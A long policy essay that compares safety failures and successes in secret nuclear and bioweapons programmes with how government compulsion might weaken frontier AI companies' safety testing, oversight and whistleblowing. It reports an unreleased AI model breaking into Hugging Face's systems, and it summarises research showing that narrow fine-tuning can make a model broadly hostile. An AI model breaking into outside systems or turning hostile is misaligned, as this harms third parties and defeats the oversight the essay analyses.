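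In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled how the danger was discovered. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements wrong, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting over the army's objections. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found boxes of uranium that Segrè had missed, just across a wall from another large stack.

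The colonel in charge at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He added, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman told the staff to separate the boxes and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. Oak Ridge also set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant so that one stuck valve would not cause an accident.

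Feynman told this as a funny story decades later, and he is its hero, so he may have embellished some details. But it is a rare account of a secret project fixing a dangerous problem before anyone died. Los Alamos could do this because its scientists understood the danger and the army could not easily ignore them.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The experimenters at Los Alamos understood criticality as well as anyone alive, so ignorance can't explain the deaths there. They measured how close a plutonium core was to criticality by surrounding it, by hand, with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working at night without another scientist present, dropped a brick of this material onto the core. He died 25 days later. The laboratory moved such experiments to a more remote site in April 1946, but staff still did urgent ones by hand.

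On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to lower half of a metal shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep a gap between the halves. The screwdriver slipped. A witness saw a blue light and felt intense heat before Slotin pushed the halves apart with his hands, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin died nine days later, and seven other people in the room were exposed to radiation. Three earlier accidents had pointed to the controls that the laboratory lacked.

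The Nuclear Museum reports that Los Alamos then halted its criticality work. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), operators used remote-controlled machines when the experiments resumed. Nobody had forced Slotin to stay, and he was about to return to his pre-war research in Chicago once he had trained a replacement. The war was also over, so wartime urgency is a weak explanation for the accident. He was probably too used to the danger, and nobody in the room stopped him.

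### The waste tank at Mayak

Mayak, a secret complex in the Urals, made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Its engineers knew that the liquid waste would give off heat for years, so they stored it in cooled tanks. In 1957 one tank's cooling failed, and the instruments did not warn staff adequately. The waste dried out and exploded on 29 September with the force of tens of tons of TNT. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity, and the wind carried about a tenth of this across a strip some 300 kilometres long.

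Officials did not tell people living downwind what had happened, and a regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. They evacuated about 1,100 people from the nearest villages within two weeks, but took nearly two years to move more than 9,000 others. Russian Life (2016) lists the accident as the "Chelyabinsk Waste Dump explosion", after the regional capital. Western writers usually name it after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's closed city was not on maps.

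The Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev, by then in exile, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority called his account rubbish. The CIA had known about the accident for years and had also kept quiet. Soviet officials confirmed it only in 1989, so other countries that stored similar waste had to wait three decades for a proper account.

By late 1968 Mayak had more safeguards, including a radiation control supervisor who could bar staff from dangerous areas, but a determined production manager could still get around him. On 10 December a vessel of plutonium solution went critical, after the shift supervisor had ordered improvised work, against the regulations, to deal with too much plutonium in a tank. Alarms sounded, the staff left, and the radiation control supervisor forbade anyone to return. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving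 the area, went back in and apparently tried to pour the solution away. This caused a larger burst of radiation, and the shift supervisor died about a month later.

### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, was working with anthrax. Staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers realised the mistake soon afterwards. If he is right, people at the laboratory knew about the release before anyone fell ill.

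The city's doctors had to work out for themselves what had happened. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues later traced the source by mapping where victims had been (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Most had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory, and animals had died in villages along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown that way on 2 April and seldom did so again that month. At least 66 people died, and the escaped spores may have weighed less than a gram.

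More people probably died because of the silence. Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release, and medical teams then gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households. Most of those who died had fallen ill after 7 April, so a warning on the first day would have given doctors at least five days to treat them before they fell ill. The number of people this would have saved is unknown.

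Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence later found signs of an accident in old satellite images and intercepts, including decontamination trucks around the laboratory. The work probably broke a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so officials had reason to hide the work as well as the missing filter. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, acknowledged that "our military developments were the cause". After the accident, the military moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan, but little is known about whether the laboratory became safer.

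### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

On 30 November 1975 an operator at the Leningrad nuclear power station disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct what followed, mostly from memoirs. After a shutdown, this type of reactor, an RBMK, builds up xenon, which absorbs neutrons and makes it hard to restart. To restart it, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods, which hold back the reaction, although the operating rules forbade a restart with so few left in the core. The station had a production plan to meet, and the operators feared their bosses and did not want to lose their bonus.

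Part of the core overheated and a fuel channel burst. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the public. A colleague on the shift later argued that the accident happened because the engineer at the controls was skilled enough to restart the reactor, which most operators could not have done.

The station belonged to the secretive ministry that made nuclear weapons, and that ministry ran its own investigation of the accident. The power ministry was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl, but its staff could not take part in the inquiry or read the results. The day after the accident, a trainee from Chernobyl asked to see the control room log and was refused because the station's director had forbidden it. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel.

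The inquiry led to improvements. According to Yusov and colleagues, engineers added control rods and automatic protection, and the operating rules were changed to require the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Chernobyl's operators had the same rule but did not know the full reason for it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an expert group's second report on the disaster, found that the operators were unaware of the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

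The operators thought the minimum number of rods helped them keep power even across a very large core, but it also affected whether the reactor could run away and whether the emergency shutdown would work. When fully withdrawn rods went in, their graphite sections could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers at another RBMK station, Ignalina in Lithuania, discovered this in 1983. The chief design organisation told all RBMK stations that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten".

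On 26 April 1986, during a test at Chernobyl, operators had fewer control rods in the core than the rule required. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded. An IAEA group thought the rods entering the core were probably a decisive factor in the explosion. The operators had been given the rule without the reasons for it, and they didn't know how dangerous it was to break it. Feynman had warned against giving people safety rules in this way when he was at Oak Ridge.

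When Soviet experts first explained the Chernobyl disaster to the International Atomic Energy Agency in August 1986, they did not mention the flaw in the control rods. They blamed the operators, and the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found their account plausible. In 1992 the group gave more weight to the reactor's design and the lack of an independent regulator, though it still thought the operators had made serious mistakes. A Soviet commission quoted reactor scientists who traced the problem to military reactors, where many years of supposedly accident-free operation had convinced designers that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. Engineers have since redesigned the rods, and an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, must now shut down if it has fewer than the equivalent of 30 control rods in the core.

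### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

The best-known dissenters in the Manhattan Project objected to the bomb or its use, not to unsafe working conditions. The project's response to them still shows how a secret organisation can treat bad news.

When Joseph Rotblat decided to leave Los Alamos in late 1944, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false. The project let him go, but he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues, so his resignation could not warn them. They heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

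James Franck, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had joined on the condition that he could give senior officials his views on the bomb's use. In June 1945 he led a committee whose report warned of a nuclear arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the war secretary, Henry Stimson. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer, found no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel may have been right, but Franck's committee had no chance to respond to its finding.

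Leo Szilard, also in Chicago, collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition to President Truman dated 17 July. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then. Oppenheimer would not let people circulate the petition at Los Alamos. It went through official channels to General Groves, who held it until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The government kept it classified for years.

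None of these men went to prison for disagreeing, but they could object only through superiors who wanted the project finished. Feynman worked under the same kind of chain of command at Oak Ridge and got an answer in five minutes. His warning concerned a danger to the project itself, and he could offer a cheap remedy.

### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is the strongest evidence that a secret military project can be safe. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, started it in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955.

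Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, so neither could easily overrule him. His office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, but fleet commanders ran the submarines. An admiral who needed a submarine at sea therefore had to deal with a separate technical office that was not responsible for the submarine's mission.

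He made named individuals responsible for specific equipment. He argued that if nobody could point to the person responsible for a failure, nobody had ever really been responsible. He also interviewed officer candidates himself and rejected many. Officers and enlisted operators typically spent about six months in a classroom and six more on a training reactor, and they had to understand the physics behind the procedures.

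Captains had to report even small reactor problems to Rickover's office. He also had his own representatives at shipyards and contractors, who reported to him separately, and inspection teams later tested crews aboard their ships. Rickover was a famously frightening boss, which might have discouraged people from giving him bad news, but a captain who hid a fault had to expect him to hear about it from someone else.

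The Navy reports no reactor accident that harmed people or the environment in more than 7,000 reactor-years. If accidents happened at a constant rate of 1 per 2,300 reactor-years, the chance of having none in 7,000 would be about 5% (e^(−7,000/2,300)). The record is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower than that, but not that it is close to zero. It also relies on the Navy's own account. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reviewed the programme's sites in 1991 and found safety practices adequate.

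The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, with 228 people aboard. Investigators did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. But the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down after flooding, leaving the crew without enough power to reach the surface, and Rickover's office later shortened the restart procedure. In 2014, the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme for cheating in exams at a training reactor. The cheating had gone on for years before a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

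Soviet submarines were just as secret and had a much worse record. When a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant in 1961, eight crew members died of radiation within weeks. An explosion during refuelling killed ten people on another submarine in 1985.

### Which causes did the damage?

| Case | Secrecy | Production pressure | Punishment of bad news | Outside review | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
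| Oak Ridge | Workers did not know the danger | High | Little sign of it | Los Alamos, after it insisted | Mostly civilians, some drafted soldiers |
| Los Alamos deaths | Experimenters knew the danger | High in 1945, lower in 1946 | Little sign of it | Weak | Neither victim was a conscript |
| Mayak, 1957 | Residents did not know | High | Plausible | Very weak | Some; staff lived in a closed city |
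| Sverdlovsk | Doctors did not know | Unclear | Plausible | None known | Military site; staff's position unclear |
| Leningrad and Chernobyl | Operators did not know the lessons | High | Yes, at Leningrad | Weak | Ordinary employees |
| US naval reactors | Strict towards outsiders | High | Crews had to report faults | Limited, but strong checks inside | Sailors could not resign |

Secrecy did the most damage when it kept information from people who needed it to protect themselves or others. Rickover's programme hid its reactor designs from foreign navies, which did not have this effect, and its safety record was good. Weak review also recurs in the accidents, and it can turn one person's mistake into a disaster because nobody else can catch it. Production pressure was strong in Rickover's programme too, so it can't be enough on its own to cause accidents.

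In 1978, uranium went critical at a government fuel plant in Idaho, though nobody was seriously exposed. A leaking valve had diluted a chemical that kept uranium from building up in a column. One alarm was broken, another had never been installed, and a chart recorder had run out of paper weeks earlier. The crew had also become much less experienced over the previous two years. The accident shows that ordinary lapses can make a plant dangerous even when no one is forced to work there. Governments could also cite it in favour of keeping experts in their jobs, since a plant can become less safe when experienced people leave.

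The cases provide little direct evidence about compulsion, because they do not compare free and compelled people doing the same work. They are also a biased sample, since people write histories of disasters more often than of laboratories where nothing happened. The naval programme shows that workers who can't resign can be very careful, but its sailors had usually volunteered for the Navy or for submarines, and Rickover could turn away anyone he thought unsuitable.

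Feynman's account of Los Alamos is closer to an experiment. He took over a group of soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment who did calculations without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, which is nine times as fast, and invented ways to correct errors without starting again. They were still under orders, so a change in compulsion can't explain the improvement. But Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the group, so better management may explain some of it.

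Compulsion could still make other problems worse. In an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2016), one drafted soldier at Oak Ridge recalled that draftees could not get family housing on the base "because we couldn't leave". This fits Justice Jackson's point in *Pollock v. Williams* about workers who can't leave. His point could also apply to dangerous conditions, but none of these accidents clearly demonstrates that.

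### Separating promotion from oversight

Rickover's system depended heavily on him personally, so President Reagan wrote its main features into an executive order in 1982, and Congress later made them permanent. The director serves for eight years and still holds positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. For the rest of the nuclear industry, Congress instead took oversight away from the agency that promoted the work.

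From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted civilian nuclear power, licensed it, and made nuclear weapons. At public hearings in the early 1970s, some government experts questioned the emergency cooling systems the commission was approving. Critics argued that an agency could not judge reactors fairly while trying to get more of them built. In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while research and weapons went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

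The reform left a gap, because the energy department still judged the safety of its own weapons plants. After Chernobyl, reviewers examined these plants more closely, including a graphite reactor at Hanford that last ran in January 1987. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and no more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Members and staff with clearances can inspect secret work, so secrecy does not justify avoiding outside review.

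The board can investigate, hold hearings and send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. It can't fine a contractor or shut down a plant on its own authority. Its powers don't cover the naval reactor programme. In 2018 the energy department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and some facilities. Congress responded in December 2019 by strengthening the board's legal right of access.

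## What would compulsion do to safety culture at an AI company?

Congress provided for inspectors at nuclear plants, but most safety practices at frontier AI companies rest on policies that each company wrote for itself and can rewrite. Although a manager who wants to delay a model can cite such a policy against the sales team, it carries far less weight against an official with a legal order because it is voluntary.

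### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July), one of the most detailed policies, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what the company has done about it, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. These reports are separate from system cards, which companies publish with a new model to describe how they tested it.

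At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is good enough to go ahead. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report and can notice if the public version omits something important. The company must bring in an outside reviewer if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out too much for a safety researcher to judge it.

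Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the reporting channel covers only breaches of this policy, not misconduct in general. The company also keeps a public log of changes to the policy, in which it has admitted lapses as small as finishing a set of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

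At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews test results and advises the leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds procedures for investigating serious incidents and reporting them to outsiders. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also began rewriting its main safety document. A company under a government deadline might not have been free to pause.

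Companies also weaken their safety commitments without a government order. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 replaced this with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Hegseth gave his ultimatum on the same day, but there is no sign of a connection. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Compulsion would therefore affect a safety culture that competition had already weakened.

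### Letters and resignations in 2026

Employees objected publicly to military contracts throughout 2026. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse what Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that nearly 100 signers were from OpenAI, so most worked at Google.

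More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's model Gemini, The Decoder reported. More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, Nolan reported. At Amazon, the group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice joined worker groups from Google and Microsoft in a letter that also asked for transparency about contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government. Organisations wrote that letter, so it does not show how many Amazon employees agreed.

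Despite the protests, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies in agreements of 1 May on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

At least five people then left over such deals and said so publicly, or had others report it:

- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".
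- A Google director left in June, as Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported.
- Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published an account of his departure in July (Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).
- Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October.

There is about one named resignation for every 200 signatures on the open letter. The true number of resignations is higher because some people leave quietly, and the BBC found others preparing to go.

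Kirsch, who left Google, told the BBC that the company seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them, according to the Chinese outlet Guancha. Liguori, who also left, described colleagues who were afraid to speak, and said her contract forbade her to criticise Google for life. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract in April, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

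### A deadline, and a model without its terms

Priority access to a model that the company has already tested does little direct harm to safety. The danger is greater when officials want a model that is still in testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one test out of 5,000, and the company planned 10,000 tests. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (4,999/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%

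If the deadline on a rated order leaves time for only 2,000 tests, the chance falls to 33%. The model is equally dangerous either way, but its system card would probably look better after the shorter testing.

An order for chips can have the same effect. The hypothetical company in the earlier example kept 20,000 chips for research, the same number the government ordered. It might take all of the chips from research to protect its customers and its next model, and that research could include safety tests.

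The company could partly defend itself by including testing in its estimate of the earliest date it can manage, though officials may call this stalling. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats test and evaluation as a "blocker" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, according to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*. The company and the Pentagon could therefore cut back their testing at the same time. In a severe attack, officials may be right that a half-tested model now is better than a fully tested one in six weeks, which is a reason to limit what the half-tested model may do while testing continues.

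Dropping the usage terms doesn't change the model, but it removes the company's means of learning what customers do with it. A risk report is less useful if the company has to guess at the most dangerous uses. Anthropic's scaling officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy, but under an order the officer could find a conflict and still be unable to turn the contract down. Few other rules would replace the usage terms. Lawfare notes that many of these deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules, so the limits are largely whatever the parties negotiated.

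### Training out a safeguard

Training a language model to stop refusing certain requests changes many of the weights that also produce the rest of its behaviour, because refusals aren't stored in a separate part that engineers can delete. A model trained to obey a harmful order might learn to obey only this customer on this subject, or it might learn that harm doesn't matter. Both lessons fit the training examples, and engineers can't reliably tell from the weights which one the model has learned, so they have to test it again.

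*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did. The effect largely disappeared when the examples made clear that the flawed code was for a security class. Training a model carefully for military use might avoid the effect in a similar way, but engineers would need time to find out.

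Lee, Loring and Ryan, three lawyers at Jones Walker, argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (2026) that removing trained safeguards produces "a fundamentally different system". That is too strong as a general rule. As they mention, Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions for national security work. But Anthropic chose those changes and could stop if a test went badly.

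In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a separate military version would need its own work at every upgrade, and he estimates that upgrades come about every two months. If testing each version takes a month, a team that used to have a month to spare between upgrades would have none. He also doubts that the staff doing the training would want it to succeed.

The Pentagon has already sought something like this by contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the department proposed the wording, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out. If so, ordinary negotiation worked as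 a safety check that an order under the DPA would remove.

### Weights and staff outside the company

After handing over its weights, the company would no longer learn of problems with the state's copy. If its engineers later found a flaw in their own version, they could only warn the ministry and hope that somebody there understood. Turner's proposal for Google, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, would have avoided this for the most sensitive work. Models used for targeting or for profiling people would run only in a cloud where the company could still monitor and suspend them. Offline copies would be for other tasks, after engineers had removed the dangerous abilities.

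A handover can also make a model safer in some respects. The government may guard the weights better than the company did, and a properly isolated network might have kept OpenAI's test model away from Hugging Face.

If the government assigned staff by order, they could no longer signal their concerns by resigning. When Liguori left, colleagues and the public learned that an engineer cared enough about the contracts to give up her job. If quitting is a crime, outsiders can't tell whether the engineers who stay agree with the project or are afraid. The company's own reporting channel would also become much less useful. At Anthropic, a report can go to the scaling officer, another executive or, if it concerns the officer, a board member, but none of them could overrule the official who now supervised the engineer.

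An agency would probably ask for some of the people who know the model's weaknesses best, leaving fewer of them to test the public version. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon shows a better way to use them. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI negotiated for its own staff to work beside government staff in classified settings. An engineer who works there by agreement can go back to the company and complain, or leave.

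Mowshowitz predicted that technical staff would "quit in droves" if the government took effective control of Anthropic. The resignations of 2026 were far fewer, but they followed contracts the companies had chosen to sign, so they are weak evidence of what staff would do under a government order if they could still leave.

### Orders to stop and orders to keep silent

An order to stop is the only one of the six demands that directly supports caution. OpenAI paused voluntarily in August, and an order can halt a company that would not. But a company that expects a shutdown like the one Anthropic faced in June, over a narrow way around its safeguards, may look less hard for such weaknesses or wait longer to report them. Published criteria would reduce this problem, because a company could tell which findings would lead to a shutdown and which would only require a repair.

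An order to stay would affect resignation in much the same way as an assignment of staff, while an order to keep silent would affect nearly everything else. Anthropic's policy lets it redact risk reports to comply with national security restrictions, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Outside reviewers normally see almost everything, but the company may withhold what the law forbids it to share. A secrecy order could therefore make the company redact so much of a public report that the policy requires an outside review, and also make it withhold the same material from the reviewer.

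Secrecy would also make incidents harder to handle. Hugging Face detected the break-in and began containing it before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The two companies then worked on it together, and senators from both parties cited the incident in a 3 August letter. If the model had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face might never have learned the source of the attack, and the senators might not have heard about the break-in.

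The government already does some of its checking in secret. The June executive order set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. FAS's *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* recommends independent assessors and published criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

### What can a whistleblower report?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. It protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an ordinary training engineer. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its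 work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and the developer. It might therefore not protect a tester who feared that a model retrained for the Pentagon would cause a disaster.

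SB 53 also does not permit anyone to reveal classified information. An employee who described a classified project to an official who lacked a clearance could face federal prosecution, even if the official worked for the state attorney general.

Section 4701 of Title 10 also lets employees of defence contractors report a substantial and specific danger to public safety to a member of Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, though they must still follow the rules on handling secrets. Contractors for intelligence agencies have a separate procedure. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. However, officials could describe a dispute over how much testing is enough as a difference of opinion about public policy, which does not count as an urgent concern.

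These laws are written for employees of contractors. If the government seized a company, its staff might have to argue that they were still covered. Engineers drafted into the armed forces would have clearer protection, because the law protects service members who lawfully contact Congress or an inspector general. But none of these procedures automatically stops the work during an investigation.

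### Would a government project be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that only a government project could protect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from Chinese spies. He also thought it reckless to let a chief executive command something as militarily important as nuclear weapons, when the state has a chain of command, courts and long experience with dangerous weapons. He expected companies to join more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with its large contractors.

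Supporters of state control add that a government could order every domestic company to pause, which no company can do. Anthropic's February rewrite supports their argument. The company dropped its promise to stop alone because competitors might continue, and a state could stop those competitors, at least within its borders.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, a rival about to lose has reason to sabotage the project or attack first. Racing also makes both sides more likely to lose control of what they build, and the winning government would have enough power to threaten its own democracy. They think the United States and China would each prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other to keep to it.

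Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accepted that a merger would end the race among Western companies, but argued that it might make China race harder and would remove the competing projects that keep one another in check. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar added in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who seize power have always needed many people to obey them, and that AI systems that follow every order could make those people unnecessary.

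This dispute is partly about factual questions. One is whether companies can secure their weights without state control. The earlier RAND finding suggests that they need the government's help, but a government can supply guards, intelligence and vetting without taking command. Two others are whether China would respond to an American project by racing or negotiating, and how well each side could verify a pause. Nobody has good evidence on either of these yet.

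They also differ on whether a government with a lead would use it to slow down. In June the US government stopped two models within hours, but in its January strategy it treated testing as an obstacle. This suggests that officials act quickly when they fear a model and dislike delay when they want one, as they would in a race. Aschenbrenner relies on a government's internal checks, while the Forethought researchers doubt that these would survive secrecy and obedient AI. Rickover's naval programme shows that secret work can have strong internal checks, but he had a separate technical office with real power, which an emergency project would have to create.

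The case for government help with security is therefore much stronger than the case for a single command. But the companies' own restraint is too unreliable to justify leaving them in charge, so the safeguards in any order matter more than who formally runs the project.

### Protections for an emergency order

Congress could put such safeguards into the DPA when it next renews it, or a president could include them in an order.

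**A right to stop unsafe work.** A named technical officer could suspend a training run or the release of a new version for up to 72 hours by stating the danger in writing. A senior official could end the suspension early, but only by signing a reply to the warning. Officials would object to a company employee holding a veto in battle, so the right should not cover a model already in use in a military operation. Turner's framework is gentler, since its review body can't block a contract, but AI staff learn from an annual report how often the leadership overrode its findings. That might be enough in peacetime, when there is time for embarrassment to influence the leadership.

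The government would need to clear a group of outside evaluators before a crisis, since vetting can take longer than the emergency. They should be able to test the model itself, particularly after retraining, and their pay should not depend on the project or the company. Anthropic's rules for reviewers are a starting point, because under them the company excludes anyone with a financial interest in it and avoids teams that depend on it for their income and reputation. Evaluators could publish a short unclassified finding, even if it said only whether the tests were adequate.

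**A channel to legislators.** Everyone working under the order should receive a written list of the cleared committee staff and inspectors they may contact, and the secrecy rules should expressly permit that contact. This permission should cover disagreements over testing that current law may dismiss as opinion. Each signed override of a safety warning should also go to the committees within a few days, so that legislators don't have to rely on a frightened engineer to report it.

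An order could expire after 90 days unless officials found again that it was needed and showed the evaluators' latest results. When it expired, assigned staff could resign and the company's usage terms would apply again. Model weights are harder to return, so the order would have to require officials to log every copy from the first day and let the evaluators check deletions against that log.
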